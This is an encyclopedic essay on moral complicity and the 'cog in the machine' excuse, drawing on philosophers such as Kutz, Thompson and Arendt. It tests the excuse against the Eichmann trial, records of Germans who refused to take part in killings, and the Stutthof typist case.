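# Moral complicity in harmful organisations: the cog-in-the-machine argument and its critics

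## What the cog-in-the-machine argument says

The cog-in-the-machine argument is the claim that someone whose part in a harmful enterprise was minor, replaceable or done under orders bears little or no responsibility for the harm. Officials of Nazi Germany are the best-known people to have used it, but soldiers, civil servants, consultants and scientists have used it too. Philosophers discuss it as a question of complicity, which is the responsibility a person incurs by helping with or taking part in a wrong that others commit.

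The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives an example much more ordinary than a war crimes trial. In Herlinde Pauer-Studer's retelling in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, an engineer designs control modules for a large company. The modules go into consumer products, but she has reason to believe that they also go into land mines, which the company sells to Third World countries. She may have doubts about what the company is doing, but she goes on designing modules.

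Suppose one of the mines kills a farmer. The engineer did not lay the mine or sell it. The vice president in charge of arms sales had much more to do with the death than she did, and the clerk who shipped the crates perhaps had less. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because she intends to do her part in what the company's people do together, regardless of how much difference her modules make. She may well reply that she was only a cog.

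### Five claims

That reply can mean at least five things, and people who give it often mean several of them at once:

- I decided nothing.
- My part was too small.
- Someone else would have done it.
- I was doing my job.
- I had no real choice.

Someone who says "I decided nothing" is claiming a lack of control. The engineer did not choose the product or the customers. Michael Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, notes that junior staff mostly form intentions in order to carry out those of their superiors, and often do not know the final purpose. A soldier loading bombs onto an aircraft does the same work whether the bombs are for a training mission, a defensive war or a genocide.

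"My part was too small" can mean two things. The engineer may mean that their share of the harm was real but tiny, which would suggest a tiny responsibility rather than none. Even then, a small share does not automatically mean a small responsibility. Skerker gives the example of Julius Caesar's assassination, where a senator who inflicted only a minor wound was still one of the assassins. But he restricts the point to groups whose members all joined for the same purpose, and the staff of a large company did not all join to sell mines. The engineer may instead mean that their share was so small that the harm would have been exactly the same without it, which is a much stronger claim and needs much more evidence.

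The claim of replaceability, "someone else would have done it", predicts what would have happened if the engineer had refused. It may be false, because if few people can design such modules, her refusal might delay the mines or make them worse. But the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, grants that the claim is more often true inside organisations than in private life, because organisations can usually replace one person with another.

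An engineer who says "I was doing my job" is claiming that she was permitted to contribute to the harm, and no longer denying that she did. This claim relies on role morality, the view that a professional role can permit or require acts that would be wrong outside it. Most people think, for example, that a defence lawyer should do her best for a client she believes is guilty. Whether an engineer's role also permits her to work on land mines is a separate question. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, replied to this kind of plea that a court tries a person and not a cog.

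Thompson advises against taking officials literally when they plead compulsion by saying "I had no real choice". They usually mean that they did not choose the range of options open to them, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but it would be unfair to judge his act against options he never had. The degree of pressure also matters. The reading notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, on a book by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, compare a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint with an engineer who helps to build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to dismiss her. Both collaborate in a wrong. The teller can be cleared of blame because of the gun, but the notes offer no such excuse for the engineer.

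A person who combines the five claims may be saying less than she seems to. If she decided nothing, did almost nothing and was easy to replace, then perhaps the harm is not hers. If she was doing her job, then perhaps the harm is partly hers but she was allowed to do what she did. If she had no real choice, then perhaps she did wrong but nobody should blame her for it. Proving one of these defences does not prove another, because they rest on different facts: who held the authority, how many other engineers the company could have hired, what the profession's rules are, and what would have happened to her if she had refused.

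The list omits "I did not know" because ignorance is a separate excuse, and a person can be a cog while knowing exactly what the machine makes. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Kutz's engineer could not rely on it much, since she already has reason to believe that her modules end up in mines.

### The argument in steps

With the engineer in the role of the cog, the main line of reasoning goes like this:

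1. The company's land mines kill and injure people.
2. The engineer did not decide that the company would make mines, and she could not have prevented it.
3. If she had refused the work, someone else would have designed the modules, and the mines would have hurt just as many people.
4. A person answers for a harm only if she could control whether it happened, or if she made a difference to it.
5. Therefore the engineer does not answer for the harm.

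People who call themselves cogs usually state the facts in the first three steps and go straight to the conclusion, leaving the fourth step unstated. That step is a moral claim, which no evidence about the company could establish. The conclusion does not follow without it, because someone could accept every fact about the engineer's position and still hold that she is responsible for the mines she helped to make.

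The premise is attractive because it looks like common sense. Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by Kutz, describes the premise's two halves as assumptions that people learn in childhood. One is that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it. The other is that I am accountable only if I could control whether it happened. Kutz treats these as separate conditions, so failing either would clear a person. The version in the fourth step is more cautious, since it clears only a person who fails both, but it is enough for the cog's argument. That version does not clear an engineer whom the company could not have replaced.

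These steps don't include "I was doing my job" or "I had no real choice". Someone who relies on either claim needs a further argument about what a role permits or how much pressure excuses. "My part was too small" supports the argument only on its stronger reading, as a reason to believe the third step.

A critic can therefore dispute the premise or the facts, which vary from case to case. A critic who rejects the premise needs another explanation of what connects a person to a harm that would have happened without her, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Kutz appeals to the participant's intentions. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks that the connection is causal, but that the usual way of counting the differences people make is wrong.

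### Causes and accomplices

To make a causal contribution is to be one of the causes of a harm, whether or not the harm would have happened anyway. To make a difference is to do something without which the harm would have been absent or smaller. Gardner gives an example of contributing without making a difference. I lend a burglar some tools, and she uses them to break into a house, but she would have got in by other means without them. My tools contributed to this burglary but did not increase the number of burglaries. English law treats me as complicit, and Gardner agrees, provided that the tools actually helped. Had she left them in the car, I would have tried to help and failed. On his view, the contribution alone gives me something to justify, even though a burglary would have happened without my tools.

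An act is pivotal if it decides the outcome. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by the psychologists Lagnado and Gerstenberg, begins with a candidate for the city council of Walton, Kentucky, whose wife rang him ten minutes before the polls closed to say that she had not had time to vote. He told her not to bother, and then he and his rival tied on 669 votes each. If she had voted for him, her vote would have been pivotal. If he had instead won by a hundred votes, every vote for him would have contributed to the victory, but none would have been pivotal. Most work in large organisations is like a vote in that second case, because it contributes to the outcome without deciding it.

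The usual test for a cause does not separate these ideas. It counts an act as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act, so the lender of the tools causes nothing. Thompson adopts an amendment from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is also a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act sufficient for the outcome been present. If no other engineers had been waiting to step in, the company could not have built these mines without the modules that Kutz's engineer designed. She is therefore a cause of the harm, although she made no difference to it.

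Thompson stresses that a person can be a cause of an outcome without being its most important cause or being responsible for all of it. Picking out someone as *the* cause involves a judgment about what we had a right to expect of that person. An oil company executive who neglected his duty may contribute less to a spill than the workers on the rig and still deserve to be named as one of its main causes.

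Whether someone counts as a cause also depends heavily on how we describe the outcome. On a strict test, nobody may count as a cause of "the environmental harm from the spill", even though several people plainly caused the failure to take the usual precautions at the well.

Lawyers and philosophers also separate the principal, who commits the wrong, from the accomplice, who helps. Gardner distinguishes them by how they causally contribute, since accomplices make their difference through principals. If I pay a hitman to kill my enemy, I cause the death through him, but he is the killer.

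In an organisation, the principal may be a group. Gardner considers the idea that an arms trader is a tiny cog in the wrongdoing of the whole arms industry, and is complicit precisely because he is a cog. So the engineer who shows that she was not the principal has made a relevant point, but she may still have been an accomplice.

### Blame, guilt and repair

"Responsible" can also mean several things about what should happen next. Blame is a moral judgment on a person for what she did. Skerker ties it to whether she had the power to refrain, whether she intended the result, and whether she knew it was likely. A person can be part of the physical chain of events that leads to a death even though she could not refrain, did not intend the death, and did not know it was likely.

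Courts decide legal guilt under rules that serve other purposes besides judging moral fault. Criminal courts generally require intention, or at least knowledge, to convict an accomplice, so a person may be morally at fault for carelessness without committing a crime. Legal liability can also extend beyond moral fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of parents who are legally liable for what their young children do.

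A duty to put things right is different again. Levine does not think that airmen who took part in a bombing raid should be accused of homicide if no single airman changed the number of deaths. But he thinks they have a permanent moral connection to the raid, which a person who stayed at home lacks, and that it calls for regret, memory, self-scrutiny and perhaps active work for peace. The engineer might be in a similar position. Even if a prosecutor had no case against her and her friends did not blame her much, she might still owe something to the people the mines injured.

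### The problem of many hands

The trouble grows when everyone in the company reasons as the engineer does. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions and policies of a modern state, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The same is true of companies and armies.

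When the engineer says "someone else would have done it", she points to a second engineer who would have taken her place and been responsible instead. But the second engineer could point to a third. Thompson concludes that if the excuse is valid for one person it may have to be valid for everyone, and then no one is responsible. Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, reaches the same result from the hidden premise. If people answer only for the effects they produce, and no individual makes a difference to the harm, then no individual answers for it. Since institutions consist only of individuals, nobody answers for what they do together. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that a company that planned for years to sell land mines would leave behind injured people but no wrongdoer, as an earthquake does.

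Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning responsibility. The first is to hold the person at the top responsible. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" tend to suffer few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. The second is to hold only the organisation responsible, which means that its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

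His example of the harm is the American commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. The commissioners deliberately blamed no individual in their report on the government's failure to prevent the attacks. One co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson complains that the report does not identify who failed to share the information, so a reader who wants to prevent the next failure cannot tell whose post to change.

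Thompson himself thinks we can trace individual responsibility much further than people usually try to, if we are strict about excuses and precise about outcomes. But he admits that after everyone has received a fair share of blame, some of the harm may still be unaccounted for. He therefore wants organisations to appoint particular people to watch for defects in their structure, so that someone can be blamed in future if the defects remain. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and describes a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think people reach such conclusions too quickly, mainly because of a fault in their method.

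An account that tries not to excuse everyone may instead blame everyone, and Skerker sees this danger in Kutz and another philosopher, Seumas Miller. On Miller's account, a board member who argues and votes against a policy is still responsible for it because she agreed to abide by the vote. As Skerker reads Kutz, complicity extends even to clerks and accountants who took part in no decision and may not know what the company is doing. Kutz does allow for degrees, and he counts it in an employee's favour if the facts were hard to find out or she had few alternatives. But Skerker thinks the only sure way to escape complicity on such a standard is to join no group at all, since even good organisations sometimes do serious harm. If a charge of complicity applies to every employer and everyone on the payroll, it cannot help people choose between employers or distinguish the vice president from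 the clerk.

Skerker's own, narrower proposal is that an employee is responsible for a particular collective act if she meant her work to contribute to it. Ignorance that is not her fault protects her only until she learns that the organisation is doing something unjust. If she then goes on contributing, she becomes culpable, and others may fairly ask her why she stayed. Kutz's engineer is somewhere between ignorance and knowledge.

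## Adolf Eichmann: the official who said he was a cog

Adolf Eichmann ran the office that organised the deportation of Europe's Jews to ghettos and death camps. He was a lieutenant colonel in the SS, the Nazi party's armed and police organisation, and headed Section IVB4 of the Reich Security Head Office, which controlled the secret police. Many officials worked under him in Berlin, and he directed advisers on "Jewish affairs" in other countries under German control or influence. He answered to Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo. Müller answered to Reinhard Heydrich and later to Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who both answered to Heinrich Himmler, the leader of the SS. Israeli agents captured Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. The following year the District Court of Jerusalem tried him under an Israeli law for punishing Nazis and their collaborators, and sentenced him to death.

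### What he pleaded

Eichmann told the court that the extermination of the Jews was one of the gravest crimes in history, but he denied that it was his crime. According to the District Court of Jerusalem's *Judgment*, he claimed that he had always acted on explicit instructions, except when a precedent exactly fitted the case. He said that Müller decided even minor matters himself, and described his own job as little more than drawing up train timetables.

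Eichmann also defended himself by citing his SS oath of loyalty. He said that at the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior officials coordinated the extermination of the Jews, he had felt like Pontius Pilate, because the men at the top had set the policy and he had only to obey. He held that responsibility and conscience were matters for heads of state. He thought he would have shot himself if his superiors had ordered him to do the killing personally.

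Eichmann claimed that he decided nothing, that his part was small and that he was doing his duty. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her report on the trial, Arendt attributes a fourth claim to him, that almost anybody could have taken his place. Eichmann's lawyer, Robert Servatius, told the court that a state depends on blind obedience, and that whether the obedient man is decorated or hanged depends on who wins.

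Eichmann repeated this defence after losing his appeal, in a letter asking Israel's president for clemency. The Independent dates the letter to 29 May 1962, a few days before Israel hanged him. DW's *Israel releases Nazi Eichmann's plea for clemency* quotes his request to distinguish the responsible leaders from people like him, "forced to serve as mere instruments in the hands of the leaders". He wrote that he had never given an order in his own name and had only ever acted "by order of" someone else.

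### The court's answer

The judges thought the plea was false. They found that Eichmann was "not a puppet in the hands of others" and that he belonged among those who pulled the strings.

Eichmann's point about acting "by order of" others was weak because every section of the Security Head Office signed its letters on behalf of the chief, so the signature did not show who had thought of a letter's contents. He had admitted to the police that he could decide anything himself so long as it fell within existing orders. He had also explained that a suggestion from his men in Paris or The Hague could go back to them two weeks later as a directive from Berlin.

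In July 1943 a Dutch lawyer went to Eichmann's office, Section IVB4, to plead for a law professor named Meyers, who was in a transit camp with his family. Eichmann was travelling, so his deputy received her. Only Himmler could let the family emigrate, but the deputy decided on the spot that they would not be sent to the East, and they survived the war in the Terezín ghetto. The section had no say in whether there would be a policy of extermination, but it could exempt a particular family.

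The judges also rejected Eichmann's description of his job. Finding freight cars in wartime was hard, but his main task was to find the Jews to fill them. In Hungary in 1944 he opposed letting thousands of Jews emigrate even though Hitler had approved it, which is difficult to reconcile with his claim that he only followed orders.

The judges also argued more generally against the claim "I decided nothing". Everyone in the Nazi state between Hitler and the lowest rank both received and gave orders, although Eichmann had divided the state into people who did one or the other. An order became more detailed each time someone passed it down, so an official who had no say in whether to deport people could have a great deal of say in how, when and whom to deport.

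The judges had to decide how much of the extermination Eichmann was legally responsible for. The prosecutor wanted to treat it as a conspiracy, in which each member is responsible for everything the others do. The judges rejected this approach because consenting to a crime, or knowing about it, isn't enough to make someone guilty of committing it. They reasoned instead that the extermination was a single crime that many people carried out in parts. If two people each forge half of a document, both are guilty of the whole forgery. In the same way, anyone who acted in the extermination and knew of the plan was a principal in all of it.

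The judges added that it made no difference how near a participant had been to the actual killer. In general, they wrote, responsibility grows as one moves away from the man who uses the weapon and up to the higher ranks of command. They meant distance up a chain of command. A cleaner in a Berlin ministry was further from the gas chambers than any guard, but it would be absurd to hold the cleaner more responsible. The remark is useful as a reply to a commander who points out that he never touched anyone, but it is little help in judging people who were far from the killing and commanded nobody.

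When the District Court of Jerusalem sentenced Eichmann, it held that each time he dispatched a train carrying a thousand people to an extermination site, he became a direct accomplice in a thousand premeditated murders (*Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, 1961). It also held that his legal and moral responsibility for them was no less than that of the person who pushed the victims into the gas chambers. The judges had already said that the guilt of all the other ministries and officials did not reduce his. This is a reply to the argument that his part was too small. On the judges' view, responsibility for a murder isn't divided among the participants, so adding more participants does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

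Although many people took part in the crime, the court could still examine what Eichmann himself did, what he knew and when. It acquitted him of crimes against the Jewish people for the period before August 1941 because it was not sure that he had intended extermination by then. It convicted him over the deportation of tens of thousands of Roma, but found no proof that he knew they were being sent to their deaths.

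Eichmann's remaining argument was that he had followed orders. The 1950 law allowed obedience only as a reason for a lighter sentence, not as a defence. The judges still asked whether the orders were "manifestly unlawful" and thought they obviously were. An earlier Israeli military court had explained this test by imagining a black flag flying over such an order. Germany's own military code, which the Nazis never repealed on this point, made a subordinate punishable as an accomplice if he knew that his orders were criminal. The judges said that they would have imposed the maximum penalty even if Eichmann had acted out of blind obedience. The Supreme Court of Israel's *The Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, the judgment on his appeal, upheld all of their conclusions.

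### A system and a person

Arendt agreed with the death sentence but did not think it should depend on how big a cog Eichmann had been. She explained why in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (2023), an essay she wrote in 1964.

Arendt begins by granting most of what officials who call themselves cogs say. To explain how a bureaucracy works, we have to describe its officials as cogs, because it must be able to lose any of them and carry on. This is the proper way to talk when comparing good and bad systems, and from that point of view it is true that if one official had not done something, somebody else could and would have. She thinks Hitler was right when he described himself as the only irreplaceable man in Germany.

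A court tries a person rather than a system, and asks whether he did what the prosecution alleges, and why. A defendant who says "I was a mere cog" is answering a question the court hasn't asked. If he insists that the system did it, the court can ask why he became a cog, or remained one, under such circumstances. If he blames someone else, he must name that person, who becomes a possible defendant too. The court considers the system only as part of his circumstances. Arendt compares it to poverty, which may mitigate a crime without excusing it.

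Arendt accepts that the harm would have happened anyway, but rejects the cog argument's premise that a person answers only for harms he could control or affect. Her question is about whether Eichmann was the one who organised the deportations, which he could control even though he could not control whether they happened. At the end of *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she writes the verdict she thinks the judges should have given. In it she tells Eichmann that there is "an abyss" between what he did and what others might have done, and that even if eighty million Germans had done the same, it would not have been an excuse.

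This may not prove anything outside a courtroom, since a court may have its own reasons for ignoring a good excuse. Arendt also makes the trial sound simpler than it was. She says that the judges discarded the whole notion of the cog, but they spent many paragraphs on whether Eichmann was a small cog, and evidently thought it worth showing that he wasn't.

Arendt's point about the abyss between what a person did and what others might have done doesn't depend on courts. If one man commits a murder that another would have committed had he refused, only the first is a murderer for it, and it is hard to see how the second man's character could improve the first man's position. A defender of the cog can reply that the victims are no better off either way, so refusing achieves nothing except keeping the official himself out of it. Many officials who stayed said something like this, and some added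 that by staying they had prevented worse, an argument that Arendt also rejected.

Arendt accepts that refusal may achieve nothing. She thinks the few Germans who refused to take part did not expect to change the world. They asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and they were unwilling to live with themselves as murderers. This explains why someone might refuse even when it makes no difference, but it probably won't persuade a person who believes that only making a difference matters.

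### Obedience and support

If asked why he remained a cog, Eichmann could say that he obeyed, as every organisation requires. Arendt thinks "obey" is the wrong word. A child or a slave who refuses to cooperate becomes helpless. A political leader, however, can begin an enterprise but needs others to finish it, and is helpless if they all stop cooperating. Arendt concludes that an adult who "obeys" a government supports it, and that Eichmann should be asked why he gave his support.

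Supporting something can mean wanting it to succeed or helping to sustain it. The argument about the helpless leader shows only that officials help to sustain the regime. A shopkeeper who pays protection money helps to sustain a gang, but we would not normally call him one of its supporters.

Arendt argues that a threat to your life may be a legal excuse for a crime but is never a moral justification. She quotes the novelist Mary McCarthy, who said that someone who points a gun at you and orders you to kill your friend is only tempting you. Arendt's view seems right, because the frightened killer has still done something wrong. But it doesn't settle whether we should blame him, and a threat may well clear someone whose contribution is smaller, as it clears a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint. Arendt does accept complete powerlessness as an excuse, but only for people who withdrew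 from public life and failed to resist, not for those who took part. She also remarks that defendants in the postwar trials pleaded fear surprisingly rarely.

A further difficulty is that the leader is helpless only if enough people stop supporting him, and Arendt has already said that the system can replace any one of them. One official's support therefore makes as little difference as one vote in a landslide. Her claim describes what all the officials did together, so something else must explain why any one of them is responsible for it.

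It also covers many people. She writes that everyone who took part in public life in Nazi Germany was implicated in some way, and she counts actors and sports journalists among those who had to accept the regime's principles. Skerker's complaint about Kutz applies here too. If a sports reporter and Eichmann both supported the regime, we need findings about authority and knowledge, like those the judges made, to tell them apart.

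Arendt thought that most respectable Germans exchanged one set of values for another as easily as people change their table manners, and that their consciences then kept working automatically under the new rules. She doubted the judges' assumption that everyone has a deep feeling for what is lawful. The black flag test assumes that a criminal order stands out as an exception. Under Hitler criminal orders were normal, and the order that seemed plainly unlawful to Eichmann, she says, was Himmler's in autumn 1944 to stop the deportations.

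If that is so, it is hard to say why we should blame him. Arendt says that people like Eichmann commit their crimes in circumstances that make it almost impossible for them to know or feel that they are doing wrong. Most accounts of blame, including Skerker's, would then excuse them, unless their ignorance was their own fault. Arendt does think that most people can judge for themselves, since this takes no great intelligence, only a willingness to think about what one is doing. The verdict she imagines for Eichmann sets aside his inner life and treats legal guilt as an objective matter, which may be enough to convict him but does not show that he was to blame.

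Eichmann is a poor example of the problem, because he seems to have known that the extermination was wrong. He told the court that he had realised at the time that it was "something illegal, something terrible". Arendt also describes an episode from September 1941, when Eichmann had to send 20,000 Jews from the Rhineland and 5,000 Roma to Riga or Minsk, where mobile killing units would have shot them at once. He sent them instead to the Łódź ghetto, where he knew that nobody had yet prepared for killing. The official in charge of the ghetto complained to Himmler, but Himmler and Heydrich protected Eichmann. Arendt concludes that his conscience worked normally for about four weeks and then began to work the opposite way. Even during those four weeks, he objected only to the murder of German Jews, not to murder in general. Still, by her account, Eichmann, who claimed that he never decided anything,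 changed the destination of 25,000 people against orders and went unpunished.

### What happened to people who refused

In her question, Arendt assumes that Eichmann could have stopped being a cog. Many Germans believed during the war that refusing an order to kill would mean death or a concentration camp, and some defendants later said so in court. Historians have since looked for cases of people who were punished this way for refusing.

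The most detailed count in English is David Kitterman's *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988). Kitterman searched the archive of the German office that investigates Nazi crimes and found 85 cases in which one or more people refused to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners. He found no proof that anyone had lost his life for refusing. In 49 of the cases (58 per cent), the refusers suffered no bad consequences, and some of them later won promotion. In 15 cases superiors reprimanded the man or made threats they did not carry out, and in 14 they transferred him, often back to Germany. Seven men lost rank or missed promotion. Three went to the front as punishment, and one of them died in action there.

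In November 1941 Nikolaus Hornig, a lieutenant in a police battalion, received an order to have 780 Soviet prisoners shot in a forest. He refused and explained to his men why the order was a crime. None of them shot anyone, although the unit did seal off the area. An SS court charged him mainly with undermining the fighting spirit of his troops, and he spent the rest of the war in the Buchenwald concentration camp, keeping his rank and pay.

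The German scholar Herbert Jäger examined 103 cases in an earlier study, published in 1967. Kitterman reports that 54 of them had no negative consequences and 35 had milder ones, such as a transfer or a reprimand. In the other 14, witnesses had originally claimed serious harm or the threat of it, but investigators disproved some of those claims and traced others to a different cause. Jäger's and Kitterman's cases overlap heavily, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. By 1995 Kitterman had collected 135 cases and had still found no one who died for refusing, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

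These numbers have limits. Recorded refusals are rare compared with the number of people who took part in the killing. Two thirds of Kitterman's refusers were officers, who knew the rules and the chain of command better than privates did. Much of the evidence comes from what people told investigators years after the war, and a man shot on the spot for refusing might have left no record. But defence lawyers had every reason to find such cases, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS* reports the historian Daniel Goldhagen's finding that they could not produce one example of a man executed or sent to a camp for refusing to kill Jews.

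A private who wrongly but sincerely believed that he would be shot also has a better excuse than the statistics suggest, because he had to act on what he knew then, and the archive at Ludwigsburg did not yet exist. Kitterman perhaps goes too far when he concludes that the regime's powers of coercion proved impotent in every documented case. The regime did lock up Hornig, whose crime, in the eyes of the court, was to teach other men that they could refuse. One case is weak evidence, but it fits Arendt's idea that a government can survive losing one supporter and has to worry about losing many.

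The same cases partly support the claim of replaceability. Bernhard Griese, who commanded a police battalion, travelled to headquarters to get a written order exempting his men from a shooting. While he was on the road, the SS security service shot the 365 Jews itself. In July 1942 Albert Battel, an army officer in Przemyśl, had bridges closed to the SS and moved 80 to 100 Jews into the army's headquarters, but the SS eventually took them. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes an infantry battalion whose commander ordered three company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas in October 1941. One complied at once and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry it out and went back to his office. In these cases a man could often refuse safely without saving anyone, so "I had no choice"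 was usually false even where "someone else would have done it" was true.

Eichmann was in an easier position than a man in a firing squad, because he needed only a different desk job. A defence witness, the SS general Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, testified that a man could escape such work by applying for a transfer, risking some disciplinary punishment but not his life. Arendt reports that Eichmann conceded at the end of the trial that he could have found some excuse to leave, as other men did, but had considered this "inadmissible". The judges did not pursue the question because they believed he had never wanted to leave.

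### The dispute over his character

Arendt saw Eichmann as a careerist who did not think about what he was doing. She called this the "banality of evil" and found it more frightening than sadism, because so many people were like him. David Cesarani, in a 2004 biography, and Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), argue that she misjudged him, and describe him as a zealous antisemite and an energetic organiser. Stangneth draws heavily on what he wrote and said as a fugitive in Argentina, when he was talking to sympathisers and had no judges to persuade. On her account, he was playing a role when he presented himself to the court as a dull official.

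The judges of 1961 had reached much the same opinion with less material. They had extracts, corrected in Eichmann's handwriting, from interviews he gave in Argentina to Willem Sassen, a former SS man. In one he recalled that the first transports from the Netherlands had rolled so well that it was marvellous, and under cross-examination he agreed that the passage was substantially correct. A defence witness who had once been his superior said that when in doubt Eichmann followed the most extreme interpretation of party doctrine. Dieter Wisliceny, who had worked for him, said Eichmann had talked of jumping into the grave laughing because he had killed five million Jews. Eichmann claimed he had meant the Russians and the Allied bombers, but the judges called this a lie.

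Some of these witnesses were accomplices who had an obvious interest in making Eichmann look worse than themselves, as the judges acknowledged when they looked for corroboration. His own words from Argentina are harder to dismiss, although he may have been boasting there, just as he may have been acting in Jerusalem. The evidence favours the judges and the later critics over Arendt. She noticed that he was anxious to have orders to cover him, and took this as a sign that he had no will of his own. But the judges pointed out that Müller was anxious about this too, and as head of the Gestapo he is not regarded as a cog.

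If the critics are right, Eichmann's plea fails because he was lying about the facts. Arendt's portrait of him fails too, and anyone who believes that thoughtless people commit great crimes without conviction will need other examples. Arendt also says that the moral issue, as distinct from the legal one, "hardly arises" with convinced adherents of the regime, who could feel defeated but not guilty. The critics think Eichmann was one of these adherents, so by her own reasoning he was the wrong person for her to ask why he had become a cog.

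Hannah Arendt's reply to the cog argument survives criticism of her portrait of Eichmann as thoughtless, because it never relied on that portrait. In the verdict she imagines, she assumes for the sake of argument that only misfortune made him a willing instrument of mass murder, and she condemns him anyway because he carried out the policy and so supported it. A zealous official would be guilty on the same grounds.

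The reply to the cog argument does lose its best-known example. Most people are confident that Eichmann was guilty, and Arendt could hope to use that confidence against everyone who pleads that they were only a cog. But if he was a fanatic with wide powers, people may be confident because of his fanaticism or his powers, and we can infer little from that about an official who had neither. The judges' remark that blind obedience would not have saved him has the same weakness, because they were speaking of a man who had taken part in crimes of such magnitude for years, and they had already found that he gave many of the orders himself.

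## Irmgard Furchner: the typist at the Stutthof camp

Irmgard Furchner was the only shorthand typist at the headquarters of Stutthof, a concentration camp near Danzig (now Gdańsk, in Poland), from June 1943 to April 1945. She had just turned 18 when she started and was 19 when she left. She gave no orders. In December 2022 the regional court at Itzehoe, in northern Germany, convicted her of aiding 10,505 murders and five attempted murders, and gave her a two-year suspended juvenile sentence. Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, dismissed her appeal on 20 August 2024, when she was 99, according to its press release *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024).

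Eichmann's judges could answer his plea that he was a cog by showing that he had been an organiser. Nobody could call Furchner an organiser, so her case is a much better test of the cog argument.

### From the bank to the camp

According to the regional court's judgment (LG Itzehoe, 2022), Furchner became a shorthand typist at a bank in April 1941, when she was 15. She handled letters about loans, kept files and sometimes helped with transfers. Two years later the bank closed her branch under a decree that released workers for the war effort, and gave her a reference praising her as conscientious and helpful. She started work at Stutthof on 1 June 1943. The judges could not establish how she got the job, but civilian women who worked for the SS usually applied for their jobs.

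Her office had a connecting door to that of the commandant, Paul Werner Hoppe. She took down his dictation in shorthand, typed it for him to sign, and sent it by post or through the teleprinter room. She also typed the orders that regulated daily life in the camp. She was cleared to handle letters at every level of secrecy.

Prisoners at Stutthof lived with constant hunger and thirst, disease, and almost no protection from the cold. Hoppe imposed these conditions, and at least 9,500 of the 10,505 murder victims died from them. The SS killed another 1,000 with the poison gas Zyklon B in the autumn of 1944, in a gas chamber and a converted railway wagon. The remaining five died in the gas chambers of Auschwitz, where Hoppe had sent them because they were too weak to work. More people died at Stutthof, but the court counted only deaths that fell within the charges and that it could prove.

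### What prosecutors had to prove

German law punishes as an accomplice anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. For decades, it was hard to say what counted as help in a camp where hundreds of people did different jobs and few killed anyone directly.

In the 1960s the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided that working in a camp built only for killing was enough to make someone an accomplice to murder. But Auschwitz was also a labour camp, and in February 1969 the court took a narrower view of it. The case concerned an SS dentist whom the trial court could not connect with any selection or gassing. The judges ruled that people who had worked "somehow" in connection with the extermination programme were not automatically responsible for everything that happened there. The BGH's *Beihilfe zum Mord durch Dienst im Konzentrationslager Auschwitz* (2016) repeats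 their examples. If mere employment were enough, a doctor who treated only the guards would be an accomplice to murder, and so would a doctor who treated sick prisoners and saved them.

The examples are good, but the ruling had a bad effect. Prosecutors took it to mean that they had to prove a defendant had helped with particular killings, which was almost impossible for a guard on a watchtower. As a result, they mostly pursued people who had been exceptionally cruel and left the rest of the camp staff alone. LG Itzehoe considers the prosecutors' interpretation a misreading of a ruling about an unusual defendant.

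In 2011 a Munich court convicted John Demjanjuk, a guard at the Sobibor extermination camp, without proof that he had helped with any particular killing. The judges reasoned that because Sobibor existed only to murder people, every kind of guard duty there furthered the murders. Demjanjuk died before the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) could review the judgment.

The BGH did review the next case, that of Oskar Gröning. He was an SS man at Auschwitz who sorted deported Jews' money by currency, kept accounts of it and took it to Berlin. On at least three days he also guarded luggage on the ramp where the trains arrived. In 2015 a court in Lüneburg sentenced him to four years in prison for aiding the murder of at least 300,000 Jews from Hungary, whom the SS killed within a few weeks in the summer of 1944.

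Gröning's three days on the ramp were easy to judge. By preventing theft in front of the new arrivals, he helped to keep them unsuspecting, and as an armed guard he helped to deter them from resisting. But most of the victims arrived on days when he wasn't there. The BGH held that he had helped with these murders too, by helping the leaders who ordered them, even though they had never heard of him. The leaders could order the killing of so many people so quickly only because they had an organisation with obedient staff in every post.

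This reasoning is almost the opposite of the cog argument, in which an official thinks that being an interchangeable part separates him from the crime. In the court's view, the leaders were counting on a supply of such people, and Gröning was one of them. The court could reason this way because German judges do not accept that a person answers only for harm he controlled or affected. Help has to further the crime or make it easier, but it need not be a cause of the result in the form it took.

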